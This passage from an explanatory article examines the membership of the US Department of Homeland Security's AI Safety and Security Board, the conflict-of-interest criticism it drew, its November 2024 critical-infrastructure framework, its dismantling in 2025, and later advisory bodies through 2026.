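Musk had more reason to be suspicious. In August 2021 the White House left him out of an event on electric vehicles, although Tesla led that market. When reporters asked why, Biden's press secretary said the three carmakers present were the largest employers of United Auto Workers members. Musk had discouraged unions at Tesla. As with the AI board, the government gave a reason based on the type of company and excluded one of the most important firms in the field. But no public evidence shows that Mayorkas considered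 Musk for the AI board and rejected him.

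## Was the membership balanced, and what became of it?

People argued over the absence of Meta and Musk, but a more serious complaint was that the companies with seats sold AI and would now advise the government on its safe use. The heads of technology companies held ten of the 22 seats, more than any other group.

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, told readers what she thought after seeing the list: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement," The Stack reported. The Stack also doubted that companies which had invested billions in AI would recommend substantial restrictions on its use, especially when infrastructure companies have so much money to spend.

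Infrastructure operators were the main audience for the board's advice and also valuable customers of the technology companies. If the board had told hospitals to wait a year before connecting language models to patient records, Microsoft, Google and Amazon would probably have lost sales.

The executives had reasons to be careful too, since none of them would want a blackout traced to their product. The bias would more likely show up in which questions the board asked. The Stack gives the example of an airline, which could use AI to spot maintenance problems but would be unwise to put it in charge of routing. A company that sells AI can readily explain how to use it safely for maintenance, but has less reason to volunteer that the airline shouldn't use it for routing at all.

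The Stack also objected that the board had no academics who had criticised the large AI companies, and named Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as examples. The two had co-led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later.

Chowdhury, whose organisation tests other companies' models, came closest to that role. The civil rights leaders, Givens, Hewitt and Wiley, could also challenge the companies, but they are lawyers. They could explain how a biased system harms the people it misjudges, but a researcher who had worked at Google would have been better placed to dispute its chief executive's technical claims. The board also had no labour union leader.

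The Associated Press, like the board's critics, noticed the tilt toward business. "Corporate executives dominate," it wrote in a news story carried by Newsday, before listing the civil rights advocates and public officials who also had seats.

### The replies

Mayorkas does not seem to have answered Gebru directly, so the defence below draws on the board's rules and what he and others said about its purpose.

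The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature", so Mayorkas could have ignored anything the executives told him. But this is a fairly weak reply to criticism of the board's membership, because governments usually appoint advisers intending to listen to them, and DHS published guidance written with the board less than seven months after naming it.

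A better reply is that the developers knew things the government didn't, such as how their models failed in testing, what unreleased models could do and how attackers tried to break in. Much of this was not public. According to the launch announcement in SecurityInfoWatch, one of the board's two initial tasks was to create a forum for sharing information about AI security risks. DHS was also short of its own experts. It had begun a campaign to hire 50 in February 2024, and was still working through more than 4,000 applications when it launched the board.

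This is a strong argument for including Altman and Amodei, but a weaker one for giving technology companies ten seats, since DHS could have questioned some of the executives as witnesses without making them members. The Stack suggested that the department's new experts could counterbalance the board, but that depended on DHS hiring them before the important decisions.

The third reply is that three civil rights leaders could not outvote 13 company heads, but they could have refused to endorse a document they disliked. That would have embarrassed a Secretary who had made a point of including them.

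### The first meeting

The board discussed civil rights at its first meeting in May 2024. Mayorkas then told a security conference that members saw civil rights as "part and parcel of safety."

Other accounts of the meeting suggest a more practical agenda. According to Biometric Update, members identified problems including the lack of common approaches to deploying AI, physical security flaws and a reluctance to share information within industries. The Record adds that the board started work on plans to guard against malicious uses of AI and unintended consequences. GovCIO reports that Mayorkas also thought the board could help align different countries' rules because of who its members were.

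These were sensible concerns, and a technology company could support all of them without selling less. No one in the public accounts asks whether some uses of AI in infrastructure should be delayed. But those accounts come mainly from Mayorkas and his department, so they are only weak evidence that nobody raised the question.

### What the November 2024 framework shows

The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS released nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The framework is the best available test of the criticism because it shows what a board with this membership advised.

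Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* lists the framework's five areas of work: securing environments, designing models responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely and monitoring its effects. DHS divided the tasks among five groups. To secure an environment, for example, an AI developer should manage access to its models and data, and an infrastructure operator should secure its existing computer systems.

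The table below draws on the summaries by Biometric Update and by Boak (2024), in *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*. The last column sorts the original 22 members by their posts in April 2024. DHS did not publish a list sorted this way, and a few members, including Krishna, Nadella and Pichai, could go in either of the first two rows.

| Group | Some of its recommended tasks | Members who fit |
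|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet hardware and software suppliers; control access; protect data centres | Huang, Krishna, Nadella, Pichai, Robbins, Selipsky, Su |
| AI developers | Build in security from the start; test for dangerous capabilities; support independent assessments of higher-risk models | Altman, Amodei, Narayen |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Account for AI in cybersecurity; protect customer data; tell people how they use AI | Bastian, Hollub, Warden |
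| Civil society, including universities | Help develop standards; research how to evaluate AI in infrastructure | Chowdhury, Givens, Hewitt, Li, Turner Lee, Wiley |
| Public sector | Support responsible adoption; advance safety standards; cooperate with other countries | Harrell, Moore, Prabhakar |

At least on paper, the board did not give most of the work to the technology companies' customers, though one might expect that outcome if the companies had controlled the result. It recommended that developers look for dangerous capabilities in their own models and let outsiders assess the riskier ones, and that cloud companies check their suppliers.

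However, the largest companies probably had to do little more than they already did to carry out these tasks. In July 2023, seven AI companies had voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models' security before release, and FedScoop describes the framework as following the example of those promises. Amodei, whose company had long argued for testing, praised the provisions for developers in a statement that Biometric Update quotes. A company could agree with the framework because the advice was good, because the company already followed most of it, or both.

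The civil rights leaders also seem to have got some of what they wanted. Federal News Network quotes the framework as recommending that public bodies avoid uses of AI that produce "discriminatory outcomes" and that they "should not fund discriminatory technologies". These recommendations are for governments, and they reach companies less directly, through a recommendation that governments make sure the private sector is protecting people's rights. Press coverage does not mention any push by the civil rights leaders for equally plain wording about companies.

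The critics' strongest evidence comes from Mayorkas, who told reporters at the launch that the framework could "ward off precipitous regulation", including laws that do not move "at the speed of business", if organisations adopted it as widely as he and the board hoped (quoted in Defense One). He chaired a board that included many AI executives, and he was presenting voluntary guidance as a way to avoid some binding rules. This went against the direction of Biden's order, which had told officials to work towards making a related set of safety guidelines mandatory.

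His wording can be read more mildly, since "precipitous" means hasty, and someone can oppose hasty laws and still want good ones. The framework itself recommended that governments use law to advance AI standards. It stated that "laws and regulations should protect individuals' fundamental rights", and also that they should help innovation and make compliance simpler, so a civil rights lawyer and a chief executive could each support part of it.

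Mayorkas said industry had been "intensely engaged" and "very, very helpful" in making the guidelines practical, according to Federal News Network. So the companies clearly influenced the framework, but the public record isn't enough to establish whether they weakened it.

An early draft with a requirement that later disappeared, or notes of an executive objecting to one, would help show whether executives on the board weakened the text. DHS has published neither, and the board's exemption from FACA meant that it did not have to. The voluntary approach isn't good evidence of lobbying on its own, because DHS had no general power to regulate AI developers and would probably have issued voluntary guidance whoever sat on the board. Every member supported the final text, but that doesn't prove much either, since they may have argued their way to a fair compromise or the text may have been too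 undemanding to be worth opposing.

The board met the loose standard of balance in its own rules, but it is less clear whether it would have met FACA's stricter test. The members in the civil rights seats had some visible effect. But companies held far more seats, and nobody on the board had the job of arguing that an operator should sometimes buy less AI.

### How the memberships ended

At the November launch, Mayorkas said he hoped the board would continue under President Trump, but that he could not speak for the next administration. The board ended within two months of Trump taking office.

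Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one list, and Trump confirmed in a March letter to the Speaker of the House that the AI order was among them. The introduction to the list criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and does not discuss AI.

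Trump's revocation cancelled the instruction to have a board, but did not by itself close the board. Mayorkas had also relied on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which was still in force, so a new Secretary could have kept the board.

The members lost their seats the same day through a separate action. Benjamine Huffman, the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, signed a memo "directing the termination of all current memberships on advisory committees within DHS, effective immediately" (Defense One, *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'*, 2025). He cited a commitment to ending the misuse of resources and a focus on national security.

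The memo almost certainly covered the AI board. It applied to every advisory committee in the department, and Reuters noted at the time that these included bodies advising on AI. On 29 January, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees DHS, wrote to the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to protest against the dismissals. His letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), lists the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board among active advisory committees.

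Peters accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers, but called the sudden dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because nobody was ready to take over. He mentioned the AI board only in the list. His main examples were other bodies, above all the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating a Chinese hack of American telephone companies.

Huffman's memo removed the committees' members but did not abolish the committees, and it referred to their future activities. The AI board's members had served just under nine months of their two-year terms. DHS abolished the board on 7 March 2025. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 13 March, ended eight bodies, including the board. It cited Trump's 19 February order to shrink the federal bureaucracy and the department's "best interest", but gave no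 reason specific to any of the eight.

DHS also said that the eight committees had fulfilled their purpose, according to a statement quoted in *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025). That is hard to believe of the AI board, which DHS had expected to meet every quarter and whose framework Mayorkas had called "a living document". But DHS gave the same explanation for bodies as different as a tribal advisory council and a data privacy committee, so it probably was not based on a close study of the AI board. Nothing in these documents suggests that the board ended because of its membership.

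### The 2026 science council and other later bodies

Two of the 22 members, Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, became federal advisers again on 25 March 2026, when Trump named the first 13 members of his President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a long-standing type of committee that covers science and technology in general. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists both, along with Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Mayorkas had left out of the DHS board. Altman was not chosen this time, and neither was Musk, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*.

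Twelve of the 13 PCAST members came from business, and the other was John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, calls this a striking departure from earlier councils. Of the 15 people who served on the council during Trump's first term, eight were university scientists and two were chief executives.

The DHS board looks quite varied next to this group. The science council's first 13 members included no civil rights leader, mayor or governor, and no union leader, although the White House said the council would study what new technologies mean for American workers. They did include the heads of a nuclear power company and a fusion start-up, whereas Mayorkas's board had nobody from the nuclear industry. The comparison has limits, because the council's job is much broader than infrastructure and it can have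 up to 24 members. Still, technology executives got seats under both presidents, and only Mayorkas's board also included civil rights leaders.

In October 2026 Trump announced a newer body that might bring some of the same groups together, a "Super Intelligence Force" (his preferred term for AI is "super intelligence") under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate the government's dealings with public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). That covers most of the interests Mayorkas had seated, but it is not clear that any of these groups has a seat on the new body. As of early December 2026, no later federal body is known to seat AI developers, infrastructure operators and civil rights groups together.
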